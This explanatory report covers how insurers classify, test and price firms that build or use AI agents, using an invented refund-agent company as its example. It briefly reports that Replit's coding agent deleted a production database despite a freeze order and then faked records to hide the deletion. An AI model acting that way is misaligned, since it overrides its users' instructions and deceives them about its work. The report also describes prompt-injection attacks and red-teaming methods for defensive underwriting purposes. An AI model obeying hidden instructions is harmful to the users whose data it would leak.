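# Underwriting frontier AI risk: how insurers classify AI firms, learn what their systems depend on, and price a changing hazard

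## How insurers classify and price a firm that builds or uses AI

A business pays an insurer a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for the kinds of loss described in the contract, called the policy. Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure a business, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters have long done this by grouping similar businesses together and looking at what each group's claims cost in past years. This method suits companies that build or use advanced AI poorly, because few of them have much of a claims history, their systems depend on suppliers the insurer never meets, and those systems change during the life of a single policy.

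### Three companies and their losses

Fernhill is an invented company with 60 employees and $10 million in yearly revenue. It sells a customer-service AI agent to airlines and shops. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with little or no human approval. Fernhill's agent reads a customer's message, looks up the booking, and issues a refund or changes a flight. Fernhill rents the underlying model from a foundation model provider, a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that trains a general-purpose AI model and supplies it to others. Fernhill is a downstream developer because it builds a product on another company's model. An airline that puts the agent on its website is a deployer.

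Any of these companies can lose money when someone outside sues it, which insurers call liability, or when its own systems, income or reputation are damaged, which they call a first-party loss.

When an airline's chatbot makes a mistake, the passenger is most likely to bring a claim against the airline, because that is the company the passenger knows. The airline's own loss might be a weekend of refunds that it did not owe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour, as its example of an unreliable agent. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so the paper's optimism about the market warrants some caution.

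The airline is the party most likely to bring a claim against Fernhill. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) expects developers and vendors to face claims about a product's design and performance, and deployers to face claims about how they supervised and used it. A downstream developer's product can do expensive damage very quickly. Replit's coding agent had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Fernhill would also lose income whenever the model provider had an outage.

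The model provider faces suits from people who never signed a contract with Fernhill or the airline, such as families bringing wrongful-death claims, authors alleging that training infringed their copyright, and businesses alleging defamation. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Google was both provider and deployer, as is common among the largest companies. A provider could also have first-party losses, such as revenue lost while its model is down.

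It is unsettled how courts would divide one bill among the three companies. Jim Olsen, chief technology officer of the software company ModelOp, suggested in an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, that the law still has to clarify whether the vendor, the company using the chatbot or the user is accountable. An underwriter who prices Fernhill therefore has to guess how courts would divide the bill, as well as estimate the technical risk.

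### From proposal form to bound policy

Fernhill, the prospective policyholder, starts with a broker, who acts for the buyer, finds insurers willing to quote and negotiates the policy wording. For AI risks, much of the broker's job is working out which policy a loss would fall under. Chubb, a large insurer, gives brokers a list of questions to raise with clients, including where the biggest AI-driven losses would fall and whether exclusions apply if AI is only part of the cause.

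The broker then submits a proposal form. One example, for technology companies like Fernhill, is At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance Short Application* (2026). Its 28 questions cover revenue, headcount, login security, backups, the largest customer contract, clauses that limit liability, and losses or claims above $10,000 in the last three years. Artificial intelligence appears once, as a box for "AI (Artificial Intelligence) generated content" in a list of needs that the applicant's technology might address. It is unclear whether Fernhill should tick it, because issuing a refund is not really generating content. The form has spaces for the names of backup vendors and remote-access products, but not for the company that supplies the AI model. This is the short version, and it authorises the insurer to make further inquiries, so an underwriter could ask who supplies the model, but nothing on the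 form would prompt the question.

Philadelphia Indemnity, another US insurer, asks for slightly more detail, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. It asks what percentage of revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and whether the applicant uses generative AI to produce original content. It doesn't meaningfully define either term. Fernhill would presumably write 100%. A rival selling help-desk software with an AI feature could honestly write either 5% or 100%.

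An applicant that answers wrongly can lose its coverage. Under At-Bay's terms, the completed form becomes part of the policy, and a misrepresentation or omission is grounds for rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed. Applicants often cannot see what AI their vendors use. A Law360 article advises them to make reasonable inquiries and, if those fail, to say so on the form. That protects the applicant, but the underwriter still doesn't know what AI the vendors use.

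The form may go straight to a carrier, the insurance company that pays claims. It may also go to a managing general agent (MGA), a specialist firm with authority to set terms and agree policies on carriers' behalf. MGAs are common in new lines of insurance, where carriers lack in-house expertise. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, describes the Canadian firm Armilla as the first MGA dedicated solely to AI liability (*Armilla AI*). Armilla names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among the underwriters behind its policy at Lloyd's.

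The carrier buys its own insurance from a reinsurer. Under a quota-share arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every premium and every loss. With a 40% share, it would pay $400,000 of a $1 million claim under Fernhill's policy. Zhu thinks this arrangement is practical for AI's early years, when insurers have little data on past losses.

Once Fernhill accepts a quote, the carrier or MGA binds the policy, which commits the insurer from an agreed date. At-Bay's application requires applicants to report any change in their answers until that date. It contains no such duty afterwards, though the policy may. A switch to a different model three months into the policy could matter more than anything Fernhill wrote on the form.

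### How the underwriter reaches a price

The underwriter puts Fernhill in a rating class, a group of policyholders that the insurer charges on the same basis because it treats their risks as similar. The class might be business software companies with revenue under $25 million. Within the class, the premium varies with exposure, the amount of insured activity. Insurers usually measure a technology company's exposure by its revenue, whereas they might measure a lorry fleet's by miles driven.

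Suppose the insurer expects companies in this class to produce two claims a year for every $1 billion of revenue, at an average cost of $400,000. Fernhill has $10 million of revenue, so the insurer expects 0.02 claims a year from it, for an expected loss of $8,000 (0.02 × $400,000). The insurer then adds a loading, the part of the premium that pays for costs, profit, uncertainty and the capital it holds against a bad year. With a loading of $7,000, Fernhill pays $15,000. These figures are invented, but the steps are ordinary, and each one assumes that Fernhill resembles the rest of its class.

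Revenue is a crude measure of a firm's exposure to AI risk. Trout and colleagues point out that a firm that occasionally runs an internal summarising bot has a very different exposure from one running many AI customer-service agents, and that AI use tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production. They would rather measure usage directly, for instance by counting calls to the model.

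Zhu would sort systems by how much authority they have. The scale runs from assistants that only draft text, through copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, agents that act alone, and teams of agents, to systems that control physical equipment. Fernhill's agent moves up a step when an airline stops having staff approve refunds, even though Fernhill's model, headcount and price list stay the same. This is sensible, because a system that can move money can cause a loss without any human action. But Zhu has no claims data to show how much each step should add to a premium, and public loss data on AI agents is still scarce.

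A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually for all claims in the policy year. A sub-limit is a lower cap on one kind of loss, and an exclusion removes cover for a kind of loss. Say Fernhill has a $5 million limit, a $500,000 sub-limit for errors in AI output, and an exclusion for losses that begin with a failure at the model provider. Its agent misquotes fares to thousands of passengers, and the airline claims $2 million. Fernhill collects at most $500,000, and nothing if the fault lay in the provider's model rather than in Fernhill's own set-up. Trout and colleagues recommend exclusions of this sort for now, but concede that it is often impossible to tell the two causes apart without proper technical logs.

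When insurers charge high-risk and low-risk buyers the same price, high-risk buyers tend to take cover and low-risk buyers tend to leave. This is called adverse selection. If Fernhill tests every release and its rival tests none, a shared premium looks expensive to Fernhill and cheap to the rival.

Moral hazard occurs when a policyholder takes less care because someone else will pay for losses. Fernhill might let its agent issue larger refunds without a person's approval once an insurer covers the agent's mistakes.

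*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports on a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. Firms that used generative AI extensively, or had experienced serious AI incidents, tended to show more interest in cover. This is only weak evidence of adverse selection, because heavy users would want more insurance even if underwriters could see their risk perfectly, and the survey measured interest, not purchases or claims.

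### Where an AI loss lands

Most companies have no insurance policy specifically for AI. They hold several older kinds of policy, which insurers call lines, and the type of harm determines which line a loss involving AI falls under.

| Line | What it mainly covers | A loss involving Fernhill's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, attacks and the outages that follow | An attacker hides instructions in an email; the agent obeys them and sends out passengers' records |
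| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' financial losses from faulty technology or services | The agent misquotes fares for a weekend, and the airline sues Fernhill |
| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | The agent tells a shop's customer that a swollen battery is safe to charge, and it catches fire |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims that a company's leaders misled investors or mismanaged the firm | Directors tell investors that the agent works unaided, when staff answer half the messages |

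The cyber example closely resembles EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot cited in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). EchoLeak exposed Copilot to hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection, and needed no click from the user. The D&O example is a case of "AI-washing", for which the US Securities and Exchange Commission has taken action against Delphia and Global Predictions. Leung and colleagues warn that D&O insurance may not cover it, because standard policies exclude deliberate falsehoods.

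The lines also leave gaps. Zhu notes that cyber policies usually require a security breach or something like one, so they may not cover an agent's mistakes when no attacker is involved. General liability suits fires and injuries but is a poor fit for purely financial loss. Technology E&O comes closest to covering Fernhill's everyday risk, but Chubb tells buyers to check whether an AI-generated error falls within the policy's definition of "professional services".

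Policies can also overlap. Leung and colleagues describe an attack that spreads through OAuth tokens, the digital keys that let one application act inside another. It can be a cyber event, an AI-agent failure and an excluded general-liability event at the same time, so the insurers have to argue about who pays what. Chaucer and Armilla have tried to avoid that argument with Vanguard AI, which pairs a cyber and technology E&O policy with a separate AI liability policy and sets in advance how the two share a mixed loss.

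Coverage is called silent when a policy does not mention AI but its general terms still cover an AI loss. The insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced, and the policyholder may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim. Affirmative coverage names AI losses and states the terms on which the insurer pays. CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced in June that it was adding explicit AI wording to seven of its policies to avoid the problems of silent coverage, while other insurers have excluded AI. A policy labelled affirmative may still not pay for an AI loss. Leung and colleagues, who catalogued such products from public materials, caution that marketing language and contract wording can differ.

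### What better wording leaves unsolved

Clear wording would tell Fernhill what it had bought. It would not tell the insurer what to charge, and here there are three difficulties.

Fernhill's agent depends on a model, cloud hosting, tools, data sources and the suppliers behind them. The insurer cannot see this dependency stack, and Fernhill itself probably knows only the parts it deals with directly.

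The rating classes are coarse. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar capability and age by different developers. The results varied greatly, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed. An insurer that asked only about revenue and headcount would have put those developers' products in the same class.

The hazard also changes over time. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that coding agents can finish without help has been doubling roughly every four months, so three years of claims would mostly come from systems that are no longer sold. Fernhill's provider may well replace the model before the first renewal.

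Insurers and researchers have taken three positions on what to do about this. The first is to put off pricing the risk, by excluding it or keeping limits low until claims data and disclosure improve. The second is to price each system from technical tests of how often and how badly it fails. The third is to accept rough prices and make them workable through compulsory insurance, a mutual owned by the AI companies, or a public scheme that takes on the largest losses.

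## The case that AI risk cannot yet be priced firm by firm

Two groups doubt that insurers can price AI risk firm by firm, for different reasons. Many US carriers think they cannot estimate AI losses well enough to sell cover for them, so they exclude or cap those losses. Some scholars make the narrower claim that insurers cannot tell a careful AI firm from a careless one. If the scholars are right, an insurer might find a tolerable price for Fernhill's whole rating class and still not know whether Fernhill should pay more or less than its rival.

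### Six tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published a list of conditions that a risk should meet before a private insurer covers it. Leung and colleagues reduce the list to six. Losses should be accidental, and the insurer should be able to estimate their frequency and cost. Losses should also be largely independent across policyholders, and the largest possible loss should have an upper limit. Buyers should be willing to pay a premium high enough to sustain the insurer. The losses should not be deliberate or the result of moral hazard.

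The authors then score particular causes of loss, and the scores vary widely. In the table below, "hallucination" means a model's confident false statement.

| Test | Hallucination | Biased decisions | Staff using unapproved AI tools | Failure of a widely shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Met | Met | Unclear | Met |
| Frequency and cost can be estimated | Met | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
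| Independent | Met | Unclear | Met | Not met |
| Largest loss has a ceiling | Met | Met | Unclear | Not met |
| Workable premium | Met | Unclear | Unclear | Not met |
| No deliberate loss or moral hazard | Met | Met | Not met | Met |

A carrier could fairly dispute the clean marks for hallucination. Leung and colleagues call pricing feasible because several insurers quote for it, but a quote shows only that an insurer is willing to guess at a price. None of the AI products they studied has a published claims record. The mark for independence is also hard to reconcile with an example from the same paper, in which an update makes a model hallucinate on one kind of prompt and so affects every business using that model.

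Security flaws make it harder to meet the requirement that insured losses be accidental. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Fernhill's agent does all three. According to Leung and colleagues, filters recognise about 95% of known attack patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. A loss like this depends more on how Fernhill set up its agent than on luck. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three abilities before negotiating a premium. That is sensible in general but hard for Fernhill, because a refund agent has to read messages, look up bookings and reply.

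The cost of AI losses is hard to estimate because they vary so much. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four examples. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Criminals using deepfaked executives took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Google faced a $110 million defamation claim, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS treats all four as the same failure, a system confidently generating false content. That seems wrong, since Arup was the victim of a fraud and Anthropic's settlement concerned copyright. But the list still supports the carriers' case, because an insurer whose policies don't mention AI may be covering several of these different risks at one price.

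A policy limit caps the loss on each contract, so carriers worry more that one model failure could produce claims on thousands of policies at once. Foundation model providers are hard to insure even individually. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks while facing multibillion-dollar claims.

In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of insurance decision-makers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. For Fernhill, whose invented premium was $15,000, 10% is $1,500. Even if the insurer spent none of that on costs, it would fund only one extra $400,000 claim every 267 years. The insurer already expected one claim every 50 years, so a 10% rise is enough only if AI increases the number of claims by less than a fifth, and nobody has the data to say whether it does.

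Berliner's list also included information asymmetry, which arises when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. It is not one of the six tests, which is an odd omission because it is probably the carriers' best argument. The Geneva Association tested generative AI against a nine-item version of the list and, according to CSIS, gave it three failing marks, five cautions and one pass. Information asymmetry and maximum possible loss both failed. (CSIS names the third failure as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another.)

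The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that underwriters were collecting little information about AI use. Nearly half of the underwriters still thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, as Trout and colleagues point out, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and questions, but underwriters who collect little data have no obvious basis for confidence in how their policyholders manage AI risk.

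### What the market covers, excludes or leaves unsaid

Leung and colleagues also tried to map which AI losses insurers cover. They compared 55 threats, largely from public catalogues by the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of these items were products or add-ons that cover AI by name, six were older lines such as cyber and D&O, and six were exclusion forms or groups of them. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings, using language models to find sources but not to choose the codes. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

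They coded 243 pairings of product and threat as affirmative (52.7%), 127 as silent (27.5%) and 91 as excluded (19.7%). The percentages leave out another 969 pairings, in which the product had nothing to do with the threat or there was too little public evidence.

These numbers are a weak guide to how much cover exists, though they appear to count against the view that AI is uninsurable. The coders marked a pairing as affirmative if a product's public description named the threat, without seeing the contract, and the paper treats the result as an upper bound. More than half of the insurance items were AI products to begin with. Each pairing also counts equally, regardless of how much insurance has been sold. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's single product accounts for 44 affirmative pairings, while the standard exclusion that any US carrier using ISO forms can adopt accounts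 for three excluded ones.

It is also unclear whether insurers cover the things that go wrong. A companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from a model's training data, had seven affirmative pairings and no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative pairings. Drift rarely makes the news, so it may have caused losses that were not recorded, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have not chosen what to cover by looking at incidents.

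A different matrix shows much less coverage. The Geneva Association adapted it from work by the broker Aon, and it sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight ordinary lines of business insurance. CSIS counts coverage as available in 13 of the 112 cells, limited in nine and excluded in 90, or 80%. Many of those 90 would presumably be uncovered whether or not AI caused the loss, since nobody expects an employment policy to pay for patent infringement. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much insurers have withdrawn because of AI.

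Neither count measures money at risk. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage. If that is roughly right, most carriers have been insuring AI agents without charging for the risk, and adding an exclusion is the quickest way for them to stop.

### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability policies build. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are additions that change a policy's terms. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of them:

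- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when these arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

Fernhill's general liability insurer could still have to pay for the swollen-battery fire described earlier if the policy had CG 40 48 attached, but it probably would not with CG 40 47.

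The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. That easily includes Fernhill's agent. Trout and colleagues think the definition works for an exclusion but object that it groups simple content generators with agents that take consequential actions. The definition's limits are also unclear. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a factory vision system that passes thousands of defective parts before anyone notices. If the system only marks each part pass or fail, lawyers could argue either way about whether the mark is a "response".

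Some carriers have gone further. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and Leung and colleagues list D&O, E&O and fiduciary cover among the lines it affects. CSIS observes that the insurer could invoke the exclusion as soon as a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. A policy with this exclusion would be almost useless to Fernhill, since every product it sells contains AI. A law firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot could also lose cover for a claim in which the chatbot played a trivial part.

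CSIS also names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax Financial among the carriers filing exclusions, and Trout and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed exclusions in 2026. In April the technology publication The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages.

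An approval allows a carrier to use the wording but doesn't show that any policy contains it. AIG secured the option to use it but said it had no current plans to do so. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Jergler in July, thought the filings would probably lead to adoption, but said nobody would know how widely carriers were using the wording until policies came up for renewal.

By late 2026 insurers were split over how to treat AI. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that there was still no clear standard and that policies silent on AI could lead to disputed claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* found some British insurers moving to affirmative wording while US carriers concentrated on exclusions. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion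 could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability and E&O policies. None of these reports gives the share of policies in force that now exclude AI, so how far insurers have withdrawn coverage remains unknown.

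### What happened with cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that AI insurance is likely to disappoint for the same reasons cyber insurance did. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and charge less to firms that took them, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen.

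One reason was poor data. Companies had to report breaches of personal information, but they could and did keep quiet about most other attacks. Insurers' own claims files also had gaps. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee an investigation, and that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could help a plaintiff. Insurers were also slow to share their data. Trout and colleagues say that carriers tend to guard data that might give them an edge in a new line, and that the major cyber carriers formed a data-sharing body, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. By then, a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 had surprised the industry, and insurers had doubled or tripled many premiums.

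Questionnaires were another weakness in cyber insurance. A company might truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. The answer also describes the company's security only on the day it was given, while the policy lasts a year. An insurer could inspect the system itself, but brokers and buyers dislike intrusive checks and may switch to a rival with a shorter form. Most cyber insurers therefore set premiums largely by revenue and sector, so a firm that spent $200,000 on better security might see no change in its premium.

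Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder. Few insurers employ people who can test an AI system, and experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They also cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. Asking applicants about access controls would help an underwriter predict breaches only if the companies without a breach lacked them less often.

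Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may model self-driving car crashes quite well, because crashes are visible and common. Their doubts are about generative and agentic systems such as Fernhill's, whose mistakes are varied and easy to hide.

They also concede that crude measures such as company size may be enough to keep insurers solvent. If cyber insurers could make money without telling good firms from bad, then the difficulty of telling AI firms apart is not by itself a reason for carriers to exclude AI. A carrier would need a further reason, such as the risk that many policyholders will claim at once.

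### What cyber insurers' loss ratios can show

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable because its overall loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, is well under control.

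A good loss ratio shows that premiums were high enough for the claims that insurers paid. It doesn't show that insurers made anyone safer. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms at $15,000 each and pays $900,000 in claims, for a loss ratio of 60%. It could bring the ratio down to 45% in any of these ways:

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raises each premium to $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $900,000 | 45% |
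| Drops 20 risky firms | $1,200,000 | $540,000 | 45% |
| Helps the firms prevent a quarter of losses | $1,500,000 | $675,000 | 45% |

Only prevention reduces the total harm. Dropping risky firms does suggest that the insurer can tell firms apart, which counts against the scholars, but the losses still happen and someone else pays for them. If one cyber insurer had a far lower ratio than another for several years, it might have chosen its customers well, charged them more, covered less by adding exclusions, or prevented attacks, and the ratios alone would not show which.

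Higher prices are plausibly part of the explanation. Many premiums at least doubled after the ransomware surge, and doubling a premium halves the loss ratio even if policyholders change nothing. Narrow cover may also have contributed. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

Surveys of insured firms have a similar problem. If firms with cyber cover report better security than firms without it, the insurer may have pushed them to improve, or it may have turned away careless firms. A study of similar firms whose insurers introduced the same requirement at different times would be more informative, because it could show whether attacks fell when the requirement took effect.

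Schwarcz and Wolff show that insurers failed to do what officials hoped, but not how secure companies would have been without cyber insurance. The spread of multi-factor authentication suggests that insurers can eventually identify a useful precaution and insist on it, but setting an accurate price for each firm requires much more.

Other legal scholars are less worried. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because policies that don't mention AI already cover much of it and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They value the US cyber market at $16.6 billion. Trout and colleagues give about $16 billion for the whole world, so at least one figure is probably wrong, but insurers built a large market either way. That precedent is a good argument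 against carriers who think AI is uninsurable, but it doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect AI insurance to exist and to do little for safety.

### What exclusion costs

If Fernhill's insurer excludes AI, Fernhill can try to recover its losses from its model provider, but it probably won't get much. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Suppose Fernhill pays its provider $600,000 a year and an airline wins $2 million for misquoted fares. Even if the provider accepted the blame, Fernhill would have to pay $1.4 million itself, or 14% of its yearly revenue. It might also lose customers, since businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured.

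Some buyers don't know they have lost cover for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that has never bought AI insurance may not notice when a renewal removes cover it had under a policy that didn't mention AI.

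The cost to the wider economy is much less certain. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that about $200 billion of US output over ten years depends on what insurers do. It started with an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's benefits, then lowered a national readiness score by 0.06 in one scenario and raised it by 0.02 in another. The company assumed the size of those adjustments, so its estimate is not evidence of how much exclusions slow adoption.

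Exclusion also makes it harder for insurers to learn. A carrier that has excluded AI has little reason to investigate an AI failure, and it never finds out what the claim would have cost. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry". It may be sensible for each carrier to let specialist insurers make the early mistakes, but it will learn little if those insurers keep their claims data private.

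Waiting for claims data might not work even if the specialists shared theirs, because older claims would come from systems no longer in use. Faster change in AI gives carriers more reason to be cautious today, but it also gives them less reason to expect that claims data will settle the matter later.

A low sub-limit seems a better form of caution than an exclusion. If Fernhill's policy paid up to $250,000 for AI errors, the insurer's loss on that policy would be small, but the insurer would still receive the claim, investigate the cause and see roughly how large the damage was. The sub-limit would not protect the insurer from a failure that hit thousands of policyholders together, so it would also have to limit how many such policies it sold.

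Governments could collect some of the missing data too. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI harms, and CSIS proposes a federal incident database. Either would help insurers estimate how often AI incidents occur, but insurers might still not know what they would have paid. That depends on settlements that companies often keep confidential and on the terms of policies that many carriers have yet to write.

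## The case for pricing AI systems from technical tests

Trout and colleagues think insurers can price AI without waiting for years of claims. Insurers would test the system a customer runs today and use the results to estimate how often it will fail and how much the failures will cost. Testing each system matters because a table of past claims averages over many systems, and two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions, filters and permissions.

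Some insurers already sell cover this way. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can "project out the probability of that model failing" (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). Michael von Gablenz, who runs AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re, says that adding new underwriting questions "is not sufficient" and that Munich Re has built a new pricing method (Risk & Insurance, 2026, *AI Risk Is Here*).

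Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has a commercial interest in the paper's subject. It sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, one of four standards that the paper compares. The paper's disclaimer says three of its authors work for AIUC, but its title page lists four, including two of the company's founders. Other authors come from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

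Trout and colleagues' best precedent for pricing AI systems from technical tests is nuclear power. They say that by the 1970s insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, and they give much of the credit to engineers who inspected the plants. If they are right, inspection can partly replace a claims history. But they also estimate that the cycle of building, using and learning from a nuclear plant takes about 50 years, compared with about eight months for an AI agent, so findings from inspecting an AI system would go out of date much sooner.

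### What an underwriter would ask

Before testing Fernhill's agent, an underwriter needs to know what it is allowed to do. Trout and colleagues would ask whether it recommends actions or carries them out, whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its job is. They would also ask which tools it can use and whether it handles text, voice, images or code.

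The next questions are about access. Under the "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of three permissions: processing text from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. This is similar to Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers an agent that cannot send messages but can delete a database. Fernhill's agent breaks this rule, so the underwriter would want to know what else stops an attacker.

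To assess oversight, Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often staff override the agent. A low rate is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who has approved 10,000 refunds in a row may be overseeing an excellent agent or may have stopped checking. Fernhill could find out by adding a few incorrect refunds to the queue and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

The underwriter would then review Fernhill's safeguards, checking whether it can return to an earlier version after a bad update, filters the model's inputs and outputs, keeps logs, records near misses, and limits how quickly the agent can act. An hourly cap on refunds, for example, would greatly limit an airline's losses if the agent wrongly issued refunds over a weekend.

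Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful questions are about staff: who is responsible for AI risk, what they have the power to stop, what their record is, and whether they can explain the safeguards. They give no data to support this, but it seems reasonable, and an interview costs much less than a technical test.

### What each test estimates

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that testers give to many models to estimate how they compare. An underwriter could use one to notice that Fernhill has chosen a weak model, but it gives almost no information about how often Fernhill's agent will issue a wrong refund.

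A performance evaluation estimates how often a system will fail in use. Testers might put Fernhill's agent through 10,000 realistic airline conversations and count the wrong refunds.

Red teaming estimates how badly a system can fail when someone attacks it. Testers might make up a death in the family, hide instructions in a forwarded email, or see how large a refund they can talk the agent into giving. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations, because an agent that refuses the first request often complies by the tenth. A 30% success rate for attacks doesn't mean that 30% of ordinary conversations will go wrong, since most customers aren't attackers.

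Chaos testing estimates how far a fault spreads. The tester breaks something on purpose, for example by making a booking tool return false fares, and watches whether the agent stops, alerts staff or keeps issuing refunds. Chaos testing is most useful for teams of agents, where one agent's bad output becomes another's input.

How much these tests can reveal depends on how much access the applicant gives the tester. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers charge meaningfully less to firms that allow deeper access. They also propose repeating the tests regularly, as some standards already require each quarter.

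### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues combine the results in a formula:

**Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Suppose Fernhill's agent handles two million tasks a year, and one task in a million causes a $50,000 loss. The expected annual loss is $100,000. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 because Fernhill has good safeguards, by 1.5 because the agent works in a sector where mistakes are expensive, and by 1.2 because one fault could hit many policyholders at once. That gives $144,000. To keep 10% of the premium as profit, the insurer divides by 0.9 and charges $160,000.

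| Input | Invented figure | Source | Measured or judged |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Severity | $50,000 | Past AI incidents and similar human errors | Partly measured |
| Probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | Performance evaluations | Measured in test conditions |
| Exposure | 2,000,000 tasks | Usage records | Measured |
| System factor | 0.8 | Underwriter's view of the safeguards | Judged |
| Sector factor | 1.5 | Underwriter's view of the industry | Judged |
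| Accumulation factor | 1.2 | Underwriter's view of shared failures | Judged |
| Profit margin | 10% | Insurer's target | Chosen |

The premium depends heavily on the three judged factors. If each should have been a quarter higher, the right premium would have been $312,500, nearly twice what Fernhill paid.

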